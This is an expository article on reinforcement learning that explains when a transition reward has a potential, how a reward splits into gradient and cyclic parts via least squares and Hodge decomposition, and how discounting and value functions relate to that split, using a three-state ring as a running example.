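# Potentials and cycles in reinforcement learning: what a scalar value function can and cannot represent of a reward

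## What does it mean for a reward to have a potential, or to have none?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, to make a series of decisions. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Most standard methods also keep an estimate, for each situation, of how much reward lies ahead. Rewards are attached to moves between situations, and a task usually has many more moves than situations. How much of a reward numbers attached to situations can reproduce depends on the total reward along routes that end where they began.

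### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward R(s,a,s'). "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The reward is a transition reward, meaning it can vary with the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches.

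Many texts write R(s,a) instead, without the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gets this shorter form by averaging R(s,a,s') over the states the action may lead to. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different text with the same main title, treats the two forms as interchangeable. They are interchangeable for finding a good policy, but not for deciding whether a reward has a potential, because an action with a random outcome can lead to two different states, and the averaged form gives both moves the same reward.

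A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An agent that follows it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1, delay does not shrink the reward, so the sum of rewards may grow without limit on a task that never ends.

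The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows that policy. V therefore depends on the policy as well as the task. Accordingly, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates prediction, which is estimating V for a fixed policy, from control, which is finding the best policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of a in s. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices in s, so an action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

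### Potentials and the loop test

The state graph of a task has a point for each state and an arrow for each possible move. Jenner and colleagues, who call it a transition graph, give the example of a two-by-two grid in which the agent cannot move directly between the two left squares and cannot move up on the right. The graph has no arrows for those moves or for diagonal ones. If two actions lead from s to the same s', the graph has two parallel arrows. A transition reward assigns a number to each arrow.

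A potential Φ is a single number on each state. Height on a hill is the picture to keep in mind. Once every spot has a height, every step between neighbouring spots has a climb, positive or negative, and the climb is the height at the end minus the height at the start. A reward has a potential when some Φ satisfies

r(s,a,s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s)

on every arrow. The right-hand side is the gradient of Φ on the graph. It does not mention the action, so parallel arrows must carry equal numbers. It also changes sign when s and s' change places, so a move back must pay the negative of the move out.

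The rewards on the arrows are enough to tell whether a potential Φ exists. The loop sum of a path that returns to its starting state is the total undiscounted reward along that path. On a graph where the agent can get from every state to every other, a reward has a potential exactly when every loop sum is zero.

One direction is a cancellation. Suppose that r has a potential, and follow a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The total reward is

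[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate height is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to the difference between the first and last heights. On a loop, sₙ = s₀, so the total is zero.

Conversely, suppose that every loop sum is zero. Fix a base state b, and let Φ(s) be the total reward along any path from b to s. To check that the choice of path does not matter, take two paths p and q from b to s. The agent can also get from s back to b by some path w. Then p followed by w is a loop, and so is q followed by w. Both loops have sum zero, so the total rewards along p and q both equal minus the total along w. Now take any arrow from s to s'. Adding this arrow to a path from b to s gives a path from b to s', so Φ(s') = Φ(s) + r(s,a,s'), as a potential requires. The choice of b only determines where Φ is zero, since any two potentials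 for the same reward differ by a constant.

Only this second half requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Suppose a one-way task leads from S to T, with a route through X that pays 2 in total and a route through Y that pays 5. The task has no loops, so no loop has a non-zero sum, but the reward still has no potential because the two routes would give T two different potentials. Jenner and colleagues call pairs of two-step routes like these diamonds, and compare the routes to define a version of curl for rewards. The cancellation works on any graph, so a single loop with a non-zero sum rules out a potential. Only loops that visit no state twice before closing need to be checked, since every other loop breaks up into these.

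### A ring of three states

Take three states A, B and C in a ring, with moves in both directions.

| Move | Reward | Reverse move | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 3 | B to A | −3 |
| B to C | 1 | C to B | −1 |
| C to A | −1 | A to C | 1 |

Any step out and back totals zero, so the reward passes the test on every two-step loop. Building heights as in the proof, with A as the base state, gives Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 4. The reward from C to A would then have to be −4, but it is −1. The loop sum is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so a potential would need Φ(A) = Φ(A) + 3. This is impossible, just as a walker on a hill cannot gain three metres on each lap of a circular path and return to the same height. In the opposite direction, the loop sum is −3.

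The excess of 3 belongs to the circuit as a whole, and an agent that keeps circling collects it on every lap. Several different changes would restore a potential, if the reverse moves were adjusted to match. We could lower C to A from −1 to −4 (and raise the reverse move to 4), lower A to B from 3 to 0, or take 1 off each of the three moves in the A–B–C direction.

### Step costs, goals and bonuses

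Non-zero loop sums are common in ordinary tasks too. Murphy's formulation of the shortest-path problem gives a reward of −1 per step in every state except the goal, which is absorbing: the agent stays there and receives no further reward. Stepping from one non-goal state to another and back has a loop sum of −2, and a loop of n steps has a loop sum of −n. The reward therefore has no exact potential if the agent can retrace even one step. The obstruction differs from the one in the ring because here a move and its reverse earn the same reward, whereas a potential requires rewards that cancel.

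A bonus for standing in one state has the same effect. If the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it arrives in a state G, and can wait there or leave and come back, the rewards around every loop through G have a positive sum.

It matters that the agent can collect the bonus more than once. Murphy also describes a row of five cells with absorbing ends, where the agent gets 1 for entering the cell at one end and 0 for everything else. Without discounting (γ = 1), this reward does have a potential, which is 1 at the goal and 0 in the other cells, because no loop contains the rewarded move. Every route that reaches the goal earns a total of 1, however long it takes. As a result, Murphy notes, the agent cannot tell from the optimal Q-values in the middle cell which way to go, since it can still reach the goal after either move.

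Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, but these can spoil the task if they create a loop with a positive sum that the designer did not intend. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball and let go of it over and over, because this two-state loop has a positive sum, and never try to win the game. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

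### What discounting changes

When γ is below 1, the gradient that matches the discounted return is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Its discounted sum over n steps telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). On a loop this equals (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is usually not zero, so we can no longer test whether a reward has a potential by checking that it sums to zero around every loop.

Jenner and colleagues replace it with a condition on infinite trajectories. A bounded reward is the discounted gradient of a bounded potential exactly when all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. The potential at each state is then the negative of the return from that state. For finite paths, having the same start and end guarantees equal returns only if the paths also have the same length, because γ weights each step by its position. To build Φ outwards from a base state in the finite case, Jenner and colleagues assume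 that the agent can wait at the base state, so that waiting steps can pad a short path to the length of a longer one.

The change of definition changes which rewards have a potential. For example, a reward of −1 on every arrow of a task that never ends has no potential in the plain sense, because its loop sums are all negative. In the discounted sense it has one, the constant 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that constant is 10, and the reward on each arrow is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. This is reasonable, because all behaviour in such a task gives the same discounted return.

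Shortest-path tasks have no potential under either definition. At γ = 0.9, the rewards for taking a step and retracing it require Φ = 10 at the ordinary states, and the reward for waiting at the goal requires Φ = 0 there. The last move into the goal would then need a reward of −10, but its reward is −1. The ring has no discounted potential either, because the two moves between A and B require Φ(B) = 3/(1 + γ), while the two moves between B and C require Φ(B) = −1/(1 + γ). Murphy's row of cells has a potential without discounting but loses it with discounting, because reaching the goal early then gives a larger return than reaching it late.

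### Three readings of a stronger claim

Most rewards have both a gradient part and a cyclic part. The gradient part is the gradient closest to the reward, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting it. No assignment of numbers to states can reproduce the cyclic part. This is a mathematical result, but the stronger claim that standard reinforcement learning can represent only the gradient part can't be tested until we specify what is supposed to represent the reward.

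One reading concerns a value function taken alone. V has one number per state, so γV(s') − V(s) is always a discounted gradient and can never match a reward that has no potential. The mismatch on a single move, r + γV(s') − V(s), is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and many learning methods adjust V to make it small on average. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) splits this error into a component that some potential explains and a residual that none can, weighting each transition by how often the policy makes it. (The paper puts the discount on the other term, u(s') − γu(s).) It treats the residual as a measure of how far a task departs from Markov dynamics, but a residual can also arise when the dynamics are Markov. In the ring, the next state depends only on the current state and move, yet a policy that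 uses all six moves leaves a residual. This reading also covers only what one can recover from V, while a complete agent has the reward or the advantages to work with as well.

The claim may instead concern a reward built from a score on states. A designer scores each state, perhaps by its distance from a goal, and rewards the agent for improving the score. By the telescoping argument, every undiscounted reward of this form has zero loop sums, so the claim is true of it almost by definition. The best-known use of such differences is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to an existing reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that this addition preserves the optimal policy, and that any other additive term may fail to do so unless one knows more about the task. Shaping keeps the original reward, including any cyclic part, whereas the reward described here consists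 only of score differences.

The last reading concerns a scalar reward fitted to people's choices between pairs of items, such as two answers to the same question. The items are the points of the graph, and the number on the arrow from X to Y is the log-odds that people prefer Y to X, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference. A model that gives each item one score and predicts the log-odds from the difference of two scores can match these numbers exactly only if they have a potential. Circular preferences have no potential, and neither do preferences that rank the items consistently but whose log-odds from X to Y and from Y to Z don't always sum to the log-odds from X to Z.

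*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) makes a similar argument in a continuous setting, for policies that generate an action by removing noise step by step. If the vector field that such a policy learns over actions is not the gradient of any scalar, the preferences it implies can run in a circle, with a₁ above a₂, a₂ above a₃ and a₃ above a₁. The paper rules out such circles by having the network output a single scalar and taking the field as its gradient. It justifies this restriction on the grounds that circular preferences are irrational and that a smaller class of functions is easier to learn. Whether the restriction is harmless depends on whether the circles in the data are errors or reflect what people really prefer.

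## How is a reward split into a gradient part and a cyclic part?

A reward that fails the loop test may still be close to one that passes it. In the ring of A, B and C, subtracting 1 from the reward for each of the three moves in one direction restored a potential, and so did subtracting 3 from the reward for a single move. To split a reward, one finds the gradient closest to it and subtracts that gradient, which leaves the cyclic part. Which gradient is closest depends on how distance is measured.

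### The closest gradient

Suppose for now that the reward for reversing a move is the negative of the reward for the move, as in the ring. Once we pick a direction for each pair of neighbouring states (an edge, in graph theory), a single number gives the reward both ways. Let r be the column of these numbers, with one entry per edge, and let Φ be the column of the potential's values, with one entry per state. The matrix B has a row for each edge and a column for each state. The row for the edge from s to s' has −1 in the column for s, +1 in the column for s' and 0 elsewhere, so the matching entry of BΦ is Φ(s') − Φ(s). The reward has a potential exactly when BΦ = r has a solution.

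When it has none, we can still choose Φ to minimise

Σ wₑ (rₑ − (BΦ)ₑ)²,

where e runs over the edges and wₑ is a positive weight for how much a mismatch on that edge counts. Let W be the diagonal matrix of these weights. Setting the derivative with respect to each Φ(s) to zero gives

BᵀWB Φ = BᵀW r.

This system always has a solution, which is unique up to adding a constant to Φ if the graph is connected. Each state has one linear equation involving only that state and its neighbours, so ordinary least-squares software can handle large graphs. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the same projection to rank items from pairwise comparisons.

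The remainder is c = r − BΦ, so the equation above becomes BᵀWc = 0. This means that c is divergence-free: at every state, the weighted remainder flowing in equals the weighted remainder flowing out. It also means that c is orthogonal to the gradient BΨ of any potential Ψ, since the weighted sum of the products of c and BΨ over all edges is zero. By Pythagoras, the weighted squared sizes of BΦ and c therefore add up to that of r.

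In the ring, take the edges in the order A to B, B to C, C to A, so that r = (3, 1, −1), and give them equal weights. The equations are

2Φ(A) − Φ(B) − Φ(C) = −4
2Φ(B) − Φ(A) − Φ(C) = 2
2Φ(C) − Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 2.

Each right-hand side is the reward on the edge into the state minus the reward on the edge out of it. The three equations sum to 0 = 0, so one of them is redundant and we can set Φ(A) = 0. Then Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 2, and

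(3, 1, −1) = (2, 0, −2) + (1, 1, 1).

The squared size of this reward is 11, with 8 from the gradient part and 3 from the cyclic part, so by this measure about 27% of the reward is cyclic. The gradient part sums to zero around the ring, so the cyclic part has the whole loop sum of 3. Subtracting a gradient from any reward leaves its sum around any loop unchanged.

Walking round the ring from A gave the heights 0, 3 and 4, which reproduce two of the moves and leave the excess of 3 on the third. The squared size of that remainder is 9, compared with 3 when the excess is spread evenly. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of absolute mismatches instead of squared ones, which makes the fit less sensitive to a few outlying edges. On the ring, the repairs all tie under that criterion, since each changes the rewards by a total of 3.

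### What the weights decide

On a single ring, the flow condition makes weight times remainder the same on every edge, so an edge with a larger weight gets a smaller share of the excess.

| Weights (AB, BC, CA) | Potential (A, B, C) | Gradient part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, −2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0, 2.25, 1.75 | 2.25, −0.5, −1.75 | 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 |
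| 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1.5, 1.75 | 1.5, 0.25, −1.75 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 |

The cyclic part sums to 3 in every row, but the order of the states changes. B and C tie under equal weights, B is higher under the second set, and C is higher under the third. So when the fitted potential is used to rank states, the order of B and C comes from the weights.

Whether a potential exists does not depend on the weights, because W does not appear in BΦ = r. If that equation has a solution, the least-squares fit finds it under any positive weights. *Topological Neural Operators* (Bastian, Leventhal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning to solve physical equations, makes the same distinction. The operator that takes differences depends only on how the pieces of the domain connect, while the one that measures net flow also depends on the weights.

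An edge with zero weight drops out of the fit. Suppose the weights count how often an agent makes each move, and the agent never moves between C and A. The two remaining edges form a path with no loop, so the heights 0, 3 and 4 fit them perfectly. Jenner and colleagues therefore require strictly positive weights, and remove a transition from the graph if they want to exclude it.

No choice of weights is obviously right. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair of items by the number of people who compared them, but note that other choices are possible. For an agent, the natural candidate is how often its policy makes each move, but then the cyclic part depends on the policy as well as the task. Equal weights seem neutral on a finite graph, but Jenner and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to continuous spaces, where a uniform density depends on how one parameterises the states.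 For example, a density that is uniform in speed is not uniform in kinetic energy.

### Short loops and holes

The cyclic part splits further. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, gives an introduction that needs only linear algebra. The curl of a reward on a triangle is the sum of the rewards around it. The Hodge decomposition then writes any reward of the present kind as the sum of three mutually orthogonal parts:

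- the gradient part;
- a local part, built by adding up circulations around triangles;
- a harmonic part, which sums to zero around every triangle and balances at every state, but has a non-zero sum around some longer loop.

Lim warns, with two small examples, that under this definition a reward can have zero curl and still have no potential. On a ring of three states with a reward of 2 on every forward move, the curl is 6. On a ring of four states with the same reward, the curl is 0 because the graph has no triangles on which to measure it. The four-state reward still has no potential, because adding the four equations that a potential would have to satisfy gives 0 = 8. This reward is purely harmonic, while the cyclic part (1, 1, 1) of our ring is purely local.

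The harmonic part belongs to loops around holes, which are regions that stay open after all the triangles are filled in. The number of harmonic dimensions equals the number of independent holes. If a graph has no holes, checking the triangles is enough to show that a reward has a potential. A graph has no holes if every state is a neighbour of every other, because any longer loop then splits into triangles.

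Which loops count as holes depends on which shapes one chooses to fill. A grid world, where an agent moves one square up, down, left or right, has no triangles, so under the triangle convention its entire cyclic part is harmonic. That is an odd way to describe a reward that circulates around one small block of four cells. Bastian and colleagues work with cell complexes, in which squares and other polygons can also be filled. With the small squares filled, an open grid has no holes, and its cyclic part is entirely local. The convention affects how the cyclic part is divided but doesn't change its total.

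### How much room each part has

A 10 by 10 grid of states has 180 undirected edges, 9 in each of its ten rows and 9 in each of its ten columns. A reward with one number per edge therefore has 180 dimensions. A potential has 100 free numbers, one per state, but adding a constant to all of them changes no difference, so the gradients fill 99 of those dimensions and the cyclic part fills the other 81.

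We can count the 81 directly. Some set of 99 edges connects all 100 states without forming a loop. For any rewards on these edges, there is a potential whose differences match them, just as there was for the first two moves around the ring. Adding any one of the other 81 edges closes a loop, and the reward on that edge need not equal the potential difference between its ends. In the grid, the 9 × 9 small squares can serve as the independent loops, and the reward sum around any other loop is a combination of the sums around these squares.

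Placing an obstacle on one interior cell removes one state and its four edges, leaving 99 states, 176 edges, 98 gradient dimensions and 78 cyclic ones. It also removes four small squares, leaving 77, one fewer than the number of cyclic dimensions. The extra dimension is harmonic, a circulation around the obstacle that cannot be detected on any of the small squares.

In denser graphs, gradients make up a smaller share of the dimensions. If an agent could move between any two of 100 states, the graph would have 4,950 edges, with 99 gradient dimensions as before and 4,851 cyclic ones. These counts describe the space of possible rewards, so a particular reward may still lie wholly in the gradient part, however few dimensions that part has. As a baseline, if the reward on each edge were independent noise with equal variance, the gradient part would hold on average 55% of the squared size on the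 grid and 2% on the fully connected graph.

### When a move and its reverse do not cancel

The classical theory assumes that the reward for a reverse move is the negative of the reward for the forward move. This suits comparisons, where preferring X to Y by some amount is the same as preferring Y to X by minus that amount. Jenner and colleagues note that rewards don't have to satisfy this assumption. For example, a reward of −1 per step violates it on every edge, because moves in both directions receive −1.

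We can fix this by giving each direction its own entry in r and its own row in B. For two opposite arrows with rewards a and b, the antisymmetric part is (a − b)/2 on the first arrow and −(a − b)/2 on the second, and the classical theory handles it. The symmetric part is (a + b)/2 on both arrows. If the two directions have equal weights, the symmetric part is orthogonal to every gradient, because a gradient has opposite values on the two arrows and the products cancel. The symmetric part therefore belongs to the cyclic part, which makes sense because stepping out and back is a loop.

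The ring has 6 arrows, so rewards on it have 6 dimensions: 2 for gradients, 1 for circulation around the ring and 3 for the symmetric part, one per edge. The 10 by 10 grid has 360 arrows, so rewards on it have 360 dimensions, with 99 for gradients, 81 for circulation and 180 for the symmetric part.

Subtracting a step cost of 1 from every move in the ring shows the pieces side by side.

| Move | Reward | Gradient | Circulation | Symmetric |
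| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C to A | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| B to A | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| C to B | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A to C | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The squared sizes satisfy 28 = 16 + 6 + 6. In the direction A–B–C, the loop sum is now 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, because the circulation and the step cost cancel. The rewards sum to −6 around the opposite lap and to −2 for every step out and back. The potential (0, 2, 2) matches all three rewards in the A–B–C direction, so an agent that only circled that way would observe no error in it.

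Unequal weights on the two directions make step costs harder to separate from gradients. Suppose moving between states X and Y gives a reward of −1 in either direction, and the agent moves from X to Y three times as often as from Y to X. (It may return by some other route.) For these two arrows alone, the best-fitting potential has Φ(Y) − Φ(X) = −0.5, so part of a uniform cost appears as a gradient. The remainders are −0.5 from X to Y and −1.5 from Y to X, which still sum to the loop's total of −2.

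The same split applies to some cases that have no obvious loop. A reward for waiting in a state goes entirely into the cyclic part, since Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state with rewards of 4 and 2, the gradient part must be the same for both. With equal weights it is 3, which leaves cyclic parts of +1 and −1. In the one-way task with two routes from S to T, where the rewards total 2 and 5, equal weights give both routes a gradient total of 3.5. The cyclic part is then −1.5 along the first route and +1.5 along the second. The decomposition counts the two routes as a loop, although no agent can travel it because one route would have to be taken backwards.

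### The discounted split

For the discounted gradient γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the matrix changes only in that its +1 entries become γ. The least-squares equation stays the same, but the flow condition changes. Jenner and colleagues define the divergence at a state as the weighted reward on outgoing arrows minus γ times the weighted reward on incoming arrows, all divided by a weight for the state. The state weights don't affect where the divergence is zero, so the split depends only on the transition weights.

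The central theorem here, from Jenner and colleagues, is a discounted counterpart of the Hodge decomposition. On a finite transition graph, every reward is the sum of a discounted gradient and a divergence-free reward in exactly one way, and the two parts are orthogonal. Jenner and colleagues define the divergence as minus the adjoint of the gradient, so a reward is orthogonal to all gradients exactly when its divergence is zero. The decomposition follows because a subspace of a finite-dimensional space and its orthogonal complement together span the space. If γ < 1 and every state lies on some loop, the potential is also unique, with no free constant.

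Triangles no longer work for measuring curl, both because rewards are not antisymmetric and because of the discount. Jenner and colleagues compare the two routes of a diamond instead. If these lead from s to t through x and y, the curl is

[r(s,x) + γr(x,t)] − [r(s,y) + γr(y,t)].

For a discounted gradient, each bracket equals γ²Φ(t) − Φ(s), so the curl is zero. Conversely, a reward with zero curl everywhere is a discounted gradient if γ < 1 and the graph is diamond-complete, meaning that any two moves from the same state can continue to a common next state. Jenner and colleagues prove this by taking two infinite paths from one state and tiling the region between them with diamonds. The difference between the two returns is the discounted sum of the curls plus a boundary term that goes to zero because of the discount.

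Any graph on which the agent can reverse every move is diamond-complete, since any two moves from s can both continue back to s. On such a graph, let k(s) be the discounted return from moving from s to a neighbour and straight back. A potential exists exactly when, at every state s, k(s) is the same for all neighbours. Solving the two equations for a pair of opposite arrows then gives Φ(s) = −k(s)/(1 − γ²). In the original ring at γ = 0.9, going from A to B and back returns 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, while going from A to C and back returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so no potential exists.

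That difference is small and vanishes as γ approaches 1, although the ring's loop sum stays at 3. At γ = 1, every trip out and back in the ring returns 0 and every diamond has zero curl, but there is still no potential. The diamond test therefore needs discounting to work, and when γ is close to 1 it gives only a small value even for a large circulation.

### What happens as γ approaches 1

A constant non-zero reward c on every arrow, like the endless step penalty in the previous section, has a potential only with discounting. That potential is −c/(1 − γ). For a reward of −1 per step, it grows from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Jenner and colleagues show that if a reward never exceeds C in absolute value and has a bounded potential, it has one that never exceeds C/(1 − γ) in absolute value, a limit the constant reward reaches.

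On a connected graph where every state lies on a loop, discounting therefore adds exactly one dimension to the space of gradients. The ring's six dimensions, one per arrow, split into 3 gradient and 3 cyclic instead of 2 and 4, and the grid's 360 split into 100 and 260 instead of 99 and 261.

A single dimension can account for much of a reward. For the ring with its step cost, the undiscounted cyclic part has squared size 12, of which the cost contributes 6. At γ = 0.9, with equal weights, the squared size falls to 6.01 because the constant cost has moved into the gradient part. It is 6.00 at γ = 0.99 and stays near 6 as γ approaches 1, then jumps to 12 at γ = 1.

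The discounted potential is about (8.60, 10.70, 10.70) at γ = 0.9 and about (98.66, 100.67, 100.67) at γ = 0.99. The gap between A and the other states stays near 2, while the level common to all the states grows without bound as γ approaches 1. This makes the potential sensitive to small errors in the average reward when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the average reward shifts the level by 1, half the gap between the states.

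Only a uniform cost disappears in this way. If moves between A and B cost more than the others, most of the difference stays in the cyclic part. The cost must also apply to waiting, unlike in a shortest-path task, where staying at the goal has zero cost.

### The smallest reward in a family

Rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which adds a discounted gradient, form a family. Jenner and colleagues prove that each family has exactly one divergence-free member, and that this member has the smallest weighted squared size in the family. It is the cyclic part of every reward in the family.

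They propose this smallest member as a standard form for comparing rewards. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form, and converting two rewards to standard form never increases the distance between them. This divergence-free form uses only the arrows of the graph, whereas an earlier standard form by Gleave and colleagues also evaluated rewards on transitions known to be impossible, which could make equivalent rewards look far apart.

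The ring has the same standard form with and without its step cost at every γ below 1, because the two rewards differ by a constant. At γ = 1, the standard forms differ by the full step cost on every transition. Two rewards from the same family have distance zero for any positive weights, but the distance between two different families depends on how heavily each transition is weighted.

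## What does a value function hold, and what does it leave over?

A learning agent usually estimates a value function V rather than fitting a potential to its reward by least squares. The differences of V also form a gradient, but this gradient depends on the policy as well as the reward. The part of the reward that V fails to reproduce is therefore not, in general, the cyclic part described in the previous section.

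### The reward rewritten in terms of V

The TD error of a move is δ = r(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s). Moving the terms around gives

r(s,a,s') = V(s) − γV(s') + δ.

This is true for any V, even a wild guess, because δ is defined to make it true. The first two terms are the discounted gradient of −V. The sign is negative because V measures the reward still to come, which goes down as the agent collects it.

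If V is the policy's own value function, averaging r + γV(s') over the states that action a can lead to gives Q(s,a). The expected TD error of the action is then Q(s,a) − V(s), which is its advantage.

The rest of δ comes from chance. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) call the advantage skill and the chance term luck, and they model luck as the choices of an imaginary player, nature, who picks the next state. Suppose a state has only one action, which gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 4 or a state with value 0. At γ = 0.9 the starting state has value 1.8, so the TD error is either +1.8 or −1.8. The action's advantage is 0 because there is no other action to take, so the whole error is luck.

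In a deterministic task there is no luck, and summing the identity along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values. The return is then V(s₀) plus the discounted sum of the advantages. Pan and Schölkopf note that this holds for any trajectory, including ones the policy would never produce, so V and the advantages of one policy are enough to calculate the return of any other behaviour. With random outcomes, the sum also includes the luck terms, but these average to zero, so the result still holds for expected returns. Pan and Schölkopf also prove that fitting all three functions to observed trajectories can recover them. The solution is unique if the behaviour that generated the data has some chance of making every possible transition.

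Under an optimal policy, no action does better than the ones the policy chooses, so the expected TD error is zero for every best action and negative for every other action.

### The ring at γ = 0.9

The ring of A, B and C, which pays 3, 1 and −1 in the A–B–C direction, has no potential with or without discounting. For an agent that always circles in the A–B–C direction,

V(A) = 3 + 0.9V(B)
V(B) = 1 + 0.9V(C)
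V(C) = −1 + 0.9V(A).

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives V(A) = 3.09 + 0.729V(A), so V(A) is 3.09/0.271, or about 11.40. The other two values are about 9.34 and 9.26.

| Move | Reward | V(s) − 0.9V(s') | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | −3 | −0.93 | −2.07 |
| C to B | −1 | 0.86 | −1.86 |
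| A to C | 1 | 3.07 | −2.07 |

All three reverse moves have negative advantages, so circling in the A–B–C direction is the best policy. The agent can solve this task even though its reward has no potential. The advantages also determine how much return the agent loses by circling the wrong way. Their discounted sum along the reverse route from A is −20, so the return is 11.40 − 20 = −8.60, which matches a direct calculation from the rewards.

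This V reproduces three rewards exactly and leaves the whole mismatch on the other three, whereas the closest gradient in the previous section spread its mismatch over all six moves. The division depends on the policy. If the agent picks either neighbour with equal probability, its values are about 1.38, −0.69 and −0.69, and V matches none of the six rewards exactly. The advantages of moves in the A–B–C direction are then 1.00 at A, 1.07 at B and 0.93 at C. The two advantages at each state average to zero, so the move in the other direction has the negative of that state's number. These advantages are close to the cyclic part of the ring, which was 1 in one direction and −1 in the other.

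### Why a single policy never meets the obstruction

Fix a policy, and let r be the column of expected rewards, with one entry per state. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy. The value function satisfies V = r + γPV, and Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give the solution as

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The inverse of I − γP exists whenever γ < 1, because it equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …. Each row of P sums to 1, so the terms shrink in proportion to the powers of γ and the sum converges.

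Rearranging the equation as r = (I − γP)V shows that any list of expected rewards has a V that reproduces it exactly, whatever the rewards add up to around loops. For the circling policy, this agrees with the equal-returns test from Jenner and colleagues, which any reward passes here because the policy allows only one trajectory from each state. For the random policy, V reproduces only the average reward in each state. At A that average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and V gives 1.38 + 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 2.

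V alone can fail to reproduce the expected rewards when a state has several actions. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk expected rewards to match but only n values. V matches them all only if every advantage is zero, in which case, by the result on returns above, every policy has the same expected return.

### Taking the discount away

At γ = 1 the equation for a fixed policy becomes r = (I − P)h, where h replaces V. It usually has no solution. Suppose the policy eventually gets from every state to every other, and let μ be its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. One more step leaves μ unchanged, so μP = μ. Multiplying both sides of the equation by μ therefore gives g = 0, where g = μr is the gain, the long-run average reward per step. The equation can have a solution only if the gain is zero. For the circling policy on the ring, adding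 the three equations is the same as applying the loop test, and it gives 3 = 0.

Subtracting the gain from every reward removes the contradiction. The result is the Poisson equation,

r − g = (I − P)h.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) states the standard result that this equation has a solution for an ergodic chain, which can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period. The gain is unique, and h is unique up to an added constant. The circling policy has a period of three steps, but its equation can still be solved.

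On the ring, adding the equations now gives 3 − 3g = 0, so g = 1. The centred rewards are 2, 0 and −2, and setting h(B) = 0 gives h = (2, 0, 0). The least-squares potential, with equal weights, was Φ = (0, 2, 2), so h is −Φ plus a constant. The two agree because equal weights leave the same remainder on each edge of a single ring, and that remainder must be the average reward. Some papers also use the word "potential" for h; *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls it the potential of the policy.

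The bias measures how far ahead of or behind the average an agent ends up because of where it started. An agent that starts at A and circles collects centred rewards that repeat 2, 0, −2, so its running total repeats 2, 2, 0. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the bias as the long-run average of this total, which is 4/3. The bias is −2/3 for an agent that starts at B or C. These biases are the values (2, 0, 0) shifted to average zero.

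The random policy has gain 0, and its bias is again (4/3, −2/3, −2/3). Its undiscounted advantages are 1 in the A–B–C direction and −1 in the other, which is the cyclic part from the previous section. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when P is symmetric, I − P is the Laplacian of the state graph. On the ring this is half the matrix in the least-squares equations, so solving for the bias h and finding the closest gradient are the same calculation. The match depends on the policy making each move as often as its reverse, and on the rewards for a move and its reverse summing to zero. Giorgi and colleagues warn that assuming a symmetric P excludes most cases of practical interest.

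### Where discounting puts the gain

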